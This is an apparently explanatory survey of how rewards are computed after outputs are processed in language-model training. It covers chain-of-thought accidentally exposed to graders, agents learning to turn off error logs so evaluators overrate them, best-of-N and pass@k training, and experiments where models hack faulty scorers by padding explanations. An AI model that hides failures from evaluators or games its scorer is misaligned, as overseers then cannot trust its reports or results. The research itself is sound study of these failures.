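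A model could raise SR by copying the question into its working, since GPT-4o-mini would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version that also deletes paraphrases of the question. Scores on that version rose too, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

An extra reward of this kind puts the working back into the score, which conflicts with the reason for leaving it out. This is probably worthwhile for a tutoring site, because students need steps they can follow, but less clearly so for a developer who wants a candid record. CIR seems the safer of the two, because it rewards the answer's dependence on the working without judging what the working contains. Fine-tuning on examples leaves the working unscored during reinforcement learning, although it teaches the model a style of explanation beforehand.

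### When the working reached the reward by mistake

The stripping step can also fail. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

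In those episodes, the program computed m(y) instead of m(g(y)), as the developers intended. Whether that changed the training depends on whether the extra text affected the score. It would not affect a program that checks a saved spreadsheet. But a preference model, which is trained to predict which outputs people like, scored some of the affected episodes, and the reasoning could have influenced its scores.

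Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one of Anthropic's tests, replacing the working with a paraphrase did not hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems, so the model was not relying there on hidden meanings in the exact wording. That test doesn't measure whether the working leaves things out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists exposure of reasoning to grading among the subjects of Anthropic's August 2026 report, so Anthropic may have updated its April account.

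Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that a simple audit would probably have caught the fault. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 reward inputs would include at least one of them in all but about 1 in 4,000 cases, though the person checking would have to know to look for reasoning. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6, because that error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes.

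Redwood also proposes an automatic test of whether g erases the working. The tester changes only the working and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than the scorer's usual random variation, the working is still affecting the metric.

OpenAI later found that some of its graders had accidentally been shown the model's reasoning. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. However, OpenAI's tests could have missed a weak effect on rare but important statements. The reviewer also thinks that spillover from ordinary training on outputs may well matter more than the accident. If so, removing the reasoning before scoring protects it less than developers might hope, even when the removal works perfectly.

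### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A scoring program ignores whatever g removes, but a human evaluator may guess at it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse training on human comparisons when the evaluator sees only part of the record, such as a log of an agent's work.

Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value to the evaluator, and O(s) the part the evaluator observes. The evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about which events s′ could have produced that observation, and judges the record by its expected value:

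G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

Two sequences of events that leave the same log get the same score, even if one is much worse. With unlimited comparisons, standard training maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of J, the average of G.

The *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the same in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy, here the truly optimal one:

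- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference. The definition doesn't require intent.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower J. It gives the evaluator a more accurate picture at the expense of results.

They prove that if observations are a fixed function of events, a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J must show at least one of these faults when compared with a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs. For any policy, J_obs − J equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the true optimum to the apparent one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference grows, which means that average overestimation has risen or average underestimation has fallen.

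### Installing software with an incomplete log

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4. The agent can also install CUDA with error messages turned off. A failure then leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, and the total is −4 − r, where r is a penalty for hiding the error, which the evaluator dislikes. Let p be the probability that the CUDA installation succeeds, and h the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log has no message about CUDA.

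The table uses r = 1 and two of the cases that Lang and colleagues tested.

| After the drivers, the agent | True value, p = 0.5 | Evaluator's score, h = 0.5 | True value, p = 0.1 | Evaluator's score, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs with errors turned off | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, logging errors is best, but training selects the version with error logging turned off because the evaluator is too willing to assume that a run with no visible errors succeeded. The average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this here, since training selects the version that logs errors once the suspicion level h is above 5/(5 + r), or 83%.

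In the second case, the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But stopping scores −4.4 because the evaluator is suspicious of a log without a CUDA message. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway, because a failure leaves a visible error. The underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0, but the true value also falls, from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. A more suspicious evaluator prevents the first fault but can cause this one.

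### What knowing the evaluator's view can recover

If the training program is given what the evaluator observed and how the evaluator forms beliefs, it can allow for both when it infers the true values. Lang and colleagues show exactly how much it can then infer. In their analysis, a matrix B converts G, the values of events, into the expected values of observations. The comparisons determine G except for two kinds of change. The first is an added constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. The second is any change that B turns into zero and that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of changes of this second kind the *ambiguity*.

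In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off. The comparisons therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. A program could wrongly infer that success with error messages off is extremely valuable and still fit every comparison.

In another example, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python library, leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the evaluator dislikes. A missing message could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never attempted it. The ambiguity is still zero, because the value of making no attempt can be determined from other logs, and the value of success follows from that.

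Lang and colleagues simulated two cases of each example. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for what the evaluator could see found it in three of the four cases. They attributed its success in the second CUDA case, where ambiguity remained, to luck. It failed in the first CUDA case, where the program still chose to turn error messages off.

These simulations gave the program the evaluator's exact beliefs, which no developer has for a real person. When the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. When there is any ambiguity, some values can't be told apart by comparing the same logs, even if the beliefs are known perfectly. To distinguish them, the evaluator would need to observe more of what happened.

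## Choosing the best of several samples

In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes N answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The raw output is all N answers, and g keeps one and erases the others. Best-of-N is the strongest case for computing the reward after processing, because the quality of the erased answers matters only if it affects which answer is chosen.

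If the scorer always identifies a right answer, the system succeeds whenever at least one of its answers is right. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

### Two policies that change places

Suppose policy A solves each problem half the time, while policy B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one answer per problem, B wins by 60% to 50%. With four answers and a perfect selector, A fails only when all four are wrong, which happens 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time. A therefore wins by about 94% to 60%. Extra tries don't help B, because its four answers to a problem are either all right or all wrong.

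A's lead depends on the selector. A's four answers include both right and wrong ones on 14 of the 16 problems. If the selector picked at random, A's score would fall to 50%. For A to beat B, the selector has to pick a right answer on at least 61% of those 14 problems.

Which policy is better depends on how the model's output is processed before it reaches the user. Ordinary training raises the average reward of single answers, so it would favour B. A developer whose product draws four answers and checks them reliably would lose 34 points by training this way.

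### Pass@k as a training reward

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, built pass@k into GRPO-style training. Their program samples a batch of answers to a problem and scores every possible set of k answers from it, giving a set 1 if it contains a right answer and 0 otherwise. Each answer's advantage is the average advantage of the sets that contain it, and the team derived an exact formula for this average. The table compares the formula's results for 16 answers and k = 4 with those of ordinary GRPO.

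| Right answers, of 16 | Ordinary GRPO: right, wrong | Pass@4 training: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87, −0.26 | +1.73, −0.12 |
| 4 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.61, −0.20 |
| 12 | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.02, −0.07 |

When 12 of the 16 answers to a problem are right, almost every set of four includes a right one, so pass@4 training gives the problem very little weight. It gives much more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. It also penalises wrong answers less, because a wrong answer is often in a set that includes a right one.

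Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, optimising pass@k multiplies each problem's ordinary gradient by k(1 − p)^(k − 1), where p is the probability that one sample is correct. With k = 4, this weight is about 2.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time.

### InfAlign's transformed reward

Pass@k works for answers that are simply right or wrong. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, consider graded scores and any procedure that a product applies to the model's outputs. They measure success by *win rate*. Let W(π) be the probability that an answer from policy π beats one from the reference model after both have gone through the procedure, with a tie counting as half a win. Training should then maximise

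W(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Training for the best single-sample win rate is generally suboptimal for this objective. Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any procedure there is a transformed reward R such that the policy maximising

average of R(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

also solves the original problem. This is the ordinary KL-penalised problem, so a developer can keep the existing training program and change only the reward.

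The existence of such a reward is not surprising. For any optimal policy π_opt that can write the same outputs as the reference, R(y) = β · log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) would do, but a developer would need to know π_opt already. The more useful part of the result describes R. If the procedure's output distribution changes smoothly with the policy, the optimum must satisfy

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), with R(y) = ∂W/∂π(y) at π = π_opt.

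An output's reward is how fast the win rate after selection would rise as the policy made that output more likely. The reward R depends on the unknown optimal policy, and solving the two equations together is infeasible for a real language model.

For best-of-N, there is a practical approximation. The selector only compares answers, so the program can replace each score with the answer's rank u, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that it beats. (Balashankar and colleagues estimated ranks from 100 reference answers per prompt.) If F(v) is the share of the trained policy's answers that rank below v, the transformed reward is

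R(u) = −N² ∫ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv, integrated from u to 1.

With N = 1, this is u plus a constant, so equal improvements in rank add equal reward. With N = 4 and a policy still close to the reference, it is (16/7) · u⁷ plus a constant. Moving an answer from rank 0.9 to 1.0 then adds about 84 times as much reward as moving one from 0.4 to 0.5. A mediocre answer is unlikely to be selected, so improving it slightly hardly affects what users receive.

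The team used the simpler function exp(10u), which came close to the optimum for N = 4 in their calculations. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. After best-of-4 selection, the win rate was up to 3% higher than with the best earlier method for helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher for summaries. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the outputs and agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the gains could differ somewhat if people were the judges.

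An attacker can also exploit selection by asking the same harmful question many times and keeping the most harmful reply, which Balashankar and colleagues model as *worst-of-N*. The transformed reward for this case is steepest at the lowest ranks, because the attacker will find the model's worst answers. The win rate under worst-of-4 selection rose by up to 5%. Optimising for best-of-N can conflict with optimising for worst-of-N in the same product, because a policy that takes risks when a selector will discard the failures gives an attacker more failures to collect.

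### Experiments that matched training to the selector

In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemma 2B on competition mathematics. During training, a learned verifier, which can make mistakes, picked one of 32 sampled answers, and the reward depended on checking that answer against the true solution. Best-of-32 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%.

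The team also trained models with the true check as both the selector and the reward. This raised pass@32 from 60% to 67%, but these models did substantially worse than the first one when the learned verifier chose the answer. Training with the learned verifier as selector didn't significantly improve pass@32. Each model did best with the kind of selector it had trained with, so training for selection in general wasn't enough.

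On programming problems, selection-aware training raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. Ordinary training probably lowered it by making the model repeat its most reliable solutions, so 16 samples covered fewer approaches.

Ordinary training doesn't always have this effect. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), plain GRPO raised a small Qwen model's pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4% across five benchmarks. The paper's own method reached 73.9% and also had higher single-answer accuracy than GRPO (46.6% compared with 42.6%). These figures come from one training seed, but they suggest that a better training algorithm can sometimes help both kinds of user.

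Balashankar and colleagues object that Chow and colleagues' objective has no KL penalty, so nothing in it protects the model's other abilities. This matters less for a model that only solves maths problems than for a general assistant.

### Users who receive a single answer

A developer may not be able to sample several answers for every user. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point to limits on cost and response time, prompts without a reliable verifier, and the need for a dependable fallback. A model trained to have its best answer picked from several can perform poorly for users who get only one, much as an agent can come to depend on its shield.

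Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, measured the trade-off on problems outside the training set. In each table cell, the number before the arrow is for a model trained for pass@1, and the number after it is for one trained for pass@8.

| Model and task | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, maths | 22.2% → 20.7% | 37.1% → 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 51.2% → 48.6% | 55.4% → 59.0% |
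| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7% → 35.8% | 55.1% → 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4% → 63.6% | 71.1% → 76.8% |

In all four cases, users with eight tries gain more than single-answer users lose, though for Llama the difference is only one to two points. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many users of each kind there are.

Barakat and colleagues attribute the loss to conflicts between problems. The model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that helps on one can hurt on another. Within a single problem there is no conflict, because anything that raises p raises both pass@1 and pass@8.

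Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. An update raises the hard problem to 12% and lowers the easy one to 86%. Average pass@1 falls from 50% to 49%. Average pass@8 rises from 78% to 82%, because the model still almost always solves the easy problem within eight tries. Training would therefore make this update if the objective were pass@8 but not if it were pass@1.

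To predict when this happens, the paper defines an *agreement score* a(x) for each problem x. It is positive if improving the model on x also tends to improve average pass@1, and negative if it tends to reduce it. With w(x) = k(1 − p)^(k − 1), the alignment between the two gradients, measured by their inner product, is

average of w(x) · a(x) = (average of w) · ‖∇ pass@1‖² + covariance of w and a.

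The first term is never negative. The gradients conflict only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it, which requires the heavily weighted hard problems to have low agreement scores. If no problem had a negative agreement score, the gradients would not conflict.

Barakat and colleagues found this pattern in two reasoning models, but they had kept only very easy and very hard problems, which probably exaggerated the conflict. They didn't use that filter in their training experiment, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on pass@8 for 500 steps. Averaged over five runs, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The two gradients pointed in roughly unrelated directions at the start and became increasingly opposed during training.

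Other experiments found no such loss. Training for best-of-32 improved Chow and colleagues' model from 22% to 26% with a single answer. Chen and colleagues report that pass@k training left pass@1 intact or improved it. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, Walder and Karkhanis raised Gemma's pass@1 to 26.7% by training for pass@8, compared with 2.0% when they trained for pass@1.

The most likely explanation is that ordinary training had stalled in the last two cases. On the puzzles, Gemma almost never found a right answer, so pass@1 training had little to reinforce. Chen and colleagues started from a model that was no longer improving much from pass@1 training. Broader exploration can help a stalled model find solutions that later improve its single answers too, but shifting effort away from easier problems is more likely to reduce single-answer performance when ordinary training is still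 working well.

There are several ways to protect users who get only one answer. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model did better than a model trained for pass@1 throughout when given several tries, and no worse when given a single try. Ramasubramanian (2026), in *The Tail and the Judge*, proposes an objective that aligns training with best-of-many selection at every number of samples at once, which should suit a product whose users get different numbers of tries.

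*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) gives a way to estimate how much later training could help users who see only one answer. It sorts problems into those the model's default answer already solves, those that only some of its K samples solve, and those that no sample solves. The change in pass@1 equals the share of problems fixed in the last two groups minus the share broken in the first. For example, if the groups make up 60%, 25% and 15% of problems, fixing two-fifths of the middle group adds 10 points, and breaking one-twentieth of the first subtracts 3. Training can gain at most 25 points from the middle group. The paper also finds that pass@1 falls when a small training budget is filled with failures regardless of whether the model could reach the right answer.

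### When the selector makes mistakes

Pass@k assumes a perfect selector. With an imperfect selector, drawing more answers can make the delivered answer worse. This can happen when, for example, 30% of a model's answers are right, 69% are wrong in ways that the scorer recognises, and 1% are wrong but the scorer rates them above every right answer.

| Answers drawn | At least one is right | Delivered answer is right |
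|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 37% |

The misleading answers are rare, but a large sample will probably contain one, and one is enough to cause a bad choice. Chow and colleagues observed a similar pattern with their learned verifier. As they drew more answers, pass@N kept rising, but the accuracy of the chosen answer eventually fell, especially when they sampled with more randomness.

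If the scorer also supplies the training reward, the misleading answers receive the highest reward, so training can make these rare errors common. If they grew from 1% to 5% of the output while right answers stayed at 30%, best-of-10 accuracy would fall from 88% to 59%. A reward such as exp(10u) increases this risk because it is steepest at the top ranks. Balashankar and colleagues report that replacing scores with ranks reduced reward hacking, but ranks preserve the scorer's order, so a wrong answer with the highest score still ranks first.

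Chow and colleagues' design avoids this when a true check is available during training. The flawed verifier is used only as g, and the true check is m. A misleading answer that the verifier selects earns 0, so the model learns to stop writing it. Ordinary training with the verifier's score as the reward did poorly in the same experiments, which the team attributes to reward hacking.

Developers can also train the selector to be stricter. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives its verifier a reward of −0.8 for accepting a wrong answer and −0.3 for rejecting a right one. This suits selection because rejecting a right answer does little harm if another sample is also right, while an accepted wrong answer may reach the user.

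### Is best-of-N a good way to select?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed over-optimisation of the selector mathematically. They measure success by expected true reward, meaning how good the delivered answer is on average. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers, and let C measure how much more often a good comparison policy writes its answers than the model does. If rewards run from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-N relative to that policy is at most about

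C/N + ε · √N.

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger draw is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the draw is also more likely to contain an answer whose score is far too high. The best N is about (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 137 answers, and each term is about 0.12. The best possible method would have a shortfall of around 0.04. The team proves that best-of-N can't close this gap in general, whatever the value of N.

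One proposed alternative to best-of-N accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, which limits the advantage of an extreme score. In tests on GSM8K school maths problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then declined as N grew, while the new method's accuracy didn't decline.

The same researcher co-wrote the reply, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. In it, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate and the scorer's error by how often it misjudges which of two answers is better. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this standard, up to a logarithmic factor.

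The two results are compatible because expected reward depends on how much better or worse an answer is, while win rate depends only on how often it is better. Suppose one selector's answers beat the reference by 1 point 90% of the time and lose by 20 points the other 10%. A second selector's answers win by 1 point 60% of the time and lose by 1 point otherwise. The first has the higher win rate, but its average change is −1.1 points, compared with +0.2 for the second. The examples that make best-of-N look poor in the first analysis involve rare answers that greatly affect expected reward but hardly change the win rate.

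Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is usually the more meaningful measure for dialogue or creative writing, where raters only compare answers and nobody observes a true numerical reward. That seems reasonable for choosing between two styles of summary, but for medical advice, one disastrous answer in ten would matter more than nine slightly better ones, even if the harm is hard to quantify. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both analyses find well-tuned best-of-N optimal.

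They also agree that best-of-N gets worse when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of the answers instead of always taking the highest. In the example with 1% misleading answers, choosing from the top tenth of 100 answers would give a right answer about 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the single highest. Drawing more answers then no longer does harm, though a developer still has to choose the fraction.

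Both analyses assume a fixed model. Selection-aware training changes the model's answers and may lead it to produce more answers that the scorer misjudges. The developer would then have to retune N or the top fraction after training, as with the threshold of a claim filter.

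## An experiment that measured the gap between the score and the truth

In most of the cases so far, researchers didn't know the true value of every output, so they inferred drift from benchmarks, samples they read, or a second model's judgement. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can compute the true value. They trained a model on deliberately faulty scores and recorded the true score of every output during training.

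### A task with a computable truth

The model explains the decisions of access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block actions by software agents. A request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the data include credentials. Each feature has a few values, so there are 124,416 possible requests. A program can apply a policy to all of them and store the decisions in a table.

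A set of features is *sufficient* for a decision if the policy would decide the same way whatever values the other features had. To test a set, the program keeps its values fixed and looks up every stored decision that matches them. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Ten features form only 1,024 possible sets, so the program can find every minimal sufficient reason.

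For example, a policy might block interns who send credentials without logging in. If no other rule applies to such a request, the minimal sufficient reason for blocking it consists of the role, the login status and the credentials, and the other seven features don't matter.

The model writes a few sentences, and an extractor lists the features they cite. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall R is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is

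2PR/(P + R),

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

This reward is an exact measure only of whether an explanation names the features that matter. The extractor is itself a processing step and discards everything except the features and the decision, so an explanation that names the right three features but misstates how they combine still scores 1.

### Eight cited features where three decide

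Late in one training run, the model explained why a policy had blocked an email. It cited the user's role, the missing login, the access scope, the email tool, personal data, credentials, the public destination and two earlier violations. Only three of these eight features mattered, so precision was 0.375 and recall was 1, which gave a true reward of 0.55.

The model was training on a *sufficiency* score, which measures how often the decision stays the same when the scorer fixes the values of the cited features and varies all the others. The decision never changed with the eight features fixed, so the explanation scored 1.00.

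The table compares some possible explanations, assuming that the three features form the only minimal reason.

| Features cited | Precision | Recall | True reward | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that decide | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two of the three | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | below 1 |
| The three and five others | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| All ten | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

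A sufficient set of features stays sufficient when more are added. A model that can't identify which features matter can therefore improve its chance of a perfect score by citing more of them, and irrelevant ones don't lower its score.

### Training on faulty scores

The team started each run from the same version of Qwen3-4B, which had a true reward of 0.731 on policies held out of training. Each run lasted 150 steps, used eight explanations per step, and computed advantages relative to the group, as in GRPO. Each faulty scorer corrupted one stage of the exact calculation. Where the table has two values, they come from two runs.

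| Scorer | Fault | True reward after training | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores padding | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.692 | 75 |
| Decision only | Ignores the cited features | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
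| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 | 0 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language-model judge | A model replaces the extractor | 0.865 | 26 |

Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to an average of 0.871. In the first sufficiency run, the sufficiency score on the held-out policies reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. By the end of training, the two sufficiency models cited an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features, compared with just under 4 for the exact-reward models. The sufficiency models' explanations had also become slightly shorter, so a check on length would not have detected the padding. The recall-only scorer had a similar effect, with a score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

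The model learned almost nothing from the decision-only scorer. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight explanations earned the same reward on 137 of the 150 steps. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the same problem in language-model judges by counting the groups in which every response gets the same reward.

With ten features, an error rate of 15% per feature changes the extracted list for about 80% of explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues describe the effect of noise as dilution, but the models trained with 15% or 30% noise ended below their starting point, so noise did more than slow learning, unlike most of the random checker errors in the arithmetic experiments. One possible reason is that eight explanations per step are too few for the errors to average out. With smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no cap on the size of updates,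 15% noise had reduced the true reward to 0.083 on a small test. Training on the exact reward had also failed in one run with those settings, ending at 0.401.

The last three scorers in the table did little or no harm. By the end of training, the outdated policy was scoring explanations more than 0.3 too low, yet the models trained with it did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. An error that is the same for every explanation cancels when training subtracts the group's average, so the scorer only needs to rank explanations correctly. One of the two runs with coarse categories scored 0.065 below the exact-reward average, slightly more than the 0.05 the team had set as the limit for a harmless scorer.

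### Auditing a scorer before training

A developer doesn't need to train a model to test how well a scorer ranks outputs. For each of 60 requests, Arunkumar and colleagues generated texts and knew which features each one cited. Some texts cited exactly the features that mattered, some cited only half of those, and some cited all ten features. Others cited only irrelevant features, gave no reasons or stated the wrong decision.

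The *selection error* is how often the scorer rates the worse of two texts higher, among pairs with different true rewards. A tie counts as half an error. For example, the sufficiency scorer makes an error by rating a text that cites all ten features (true reward 0.46) above one that cites two of the three that matter (0.80). It makes half an error by giving the ten-feature text the same score as the perfect text.

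The audit also measures whether each scorer is *optimistic* (its scores are too high on average) or *pessimistic* (too low on average). The last column gives the true reward lost compared with the exact-reward average of 0.871.

| Scorer | Selection error | Average error in the score | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.158 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.204, 0.232 |
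| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.179 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.027, 0.065 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.051 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.193, 0.223 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.230 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.006 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | −0.003, 0.031 |

In an earlier audit on a single fixed policy, the decision-only scorer had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. The audit was most useful for the language-model judge. At the start of training, the judge gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731, so the team informally expected reward hacking. But the judge's selection error was low, and training on it did no measurable harm, though this was a single run.

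The team fitted a simple formula to these results. If s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that gave a signal, then

true reward lost ≈ 1.81 · s · u for optimistic scorers, and 0.77 · s · u for pessimistic ones.

For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, close to the actual loss of 0.204. For the decision-only scorer, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual loss.

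The formula makes optimistic scorers about 2.3 times as harmful for the same s · u. The total losses in these runs don't show such a difference. The sufficiency scorer and 15% noise had similar selection errors and caused similar total losses, but the sufficiency runs caused theirs in only 55% to 66% of the steps. The paper's explanation is that an optimistic scorer rewards a bad habit the model can learn, such as padding, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples.

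The team finished these runs before it carried out the audit in the table, so the formula was also not a prediction for them.

### What the replications confirmed

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program for different software and hardware and tried other settings, including a second model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Training with the sufficiency scorer lowered the true reward in all ten new comparisons, and in seven the drop was more than twice its standard error. In every comparison, the model trained with the scorer cited more features than the one trained with the exact reward.

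The size of the loss did not replicate, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the first replication, but the actual loss was 0.084. The team checked the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training, but none of them explained the difference. Giving Phi-3.5-mini more preparatory training raised its loss from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that a model must be fairly competent before it can exploit the scorer.

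The new runs gave more direct evidence that optimistic scorers are worse. With matching settings, the losses in two runs were 0.083 and 0.093 with the sufficiency scorer, compared with 0.018 and 0.012 with 15% noise. The team estimated that optimistic scorers caused 3.2 times as much loss for the same s · u, but the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. The decision-only scorer's losses varied widely, at 0.019 and 0.094.

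All these results come from models of at most about 4 billion parameters, one kind of task and one training recipe. An 8-billion-parameter model didn't fit in the available memory. The team also trained on 14 real public policies. That task was so easy that even the exact reward gave no signal on 85 of 150 steps, and no loss was distinguishable from zero.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested a similar audit on GSM8K, where the right answers are known. Small models trained on verdicts from language-model judges that could not see the right answers. Wang measured each judge's AUC, the chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one. When answers are either right or wrong, AUC equals one minus the selection error.

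Across 12 pairings of a model and a judge, judges with a higher AUC tended to accept, by the end, a smaller share of the wrong answers they would have rejected at the start. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. AUC was much less reliable for predicting the result of a single pairing. Three judges of the same small model had AUCs of 0.844, 0.842 and 0.829, but they came to accept 82%, 67% and 85% of those wrong answers. An audit can therefore help a developer reject a bad scorer, but a scorer that passes doesn't guarantee a safe training run.

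### A stronger scorer kept out of training

Few tasks have a table of every possible case. The training data can't replace such a table because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones that the verifier accepted. Researchers usually approximate the truth with a stronger scorer that evaluates the model at intervals but never supplies its reward.

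Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this method for medical and science questions. Each question had a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model (the verifier) judged which criteria an answer met. They trained one version of the policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more advanced models also evaluated the answers, but its judgments were not used in training. The weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

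The team also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, quality peaked at step 200 and then declined. The paper reports that the model lost 25% of its gain, although its published scores imply about 19%. With the strong verifier, quality improved until step 350 and then levelled off. The weak verifier's own score rose almost to the end of training, so it did not show the decline in quality.

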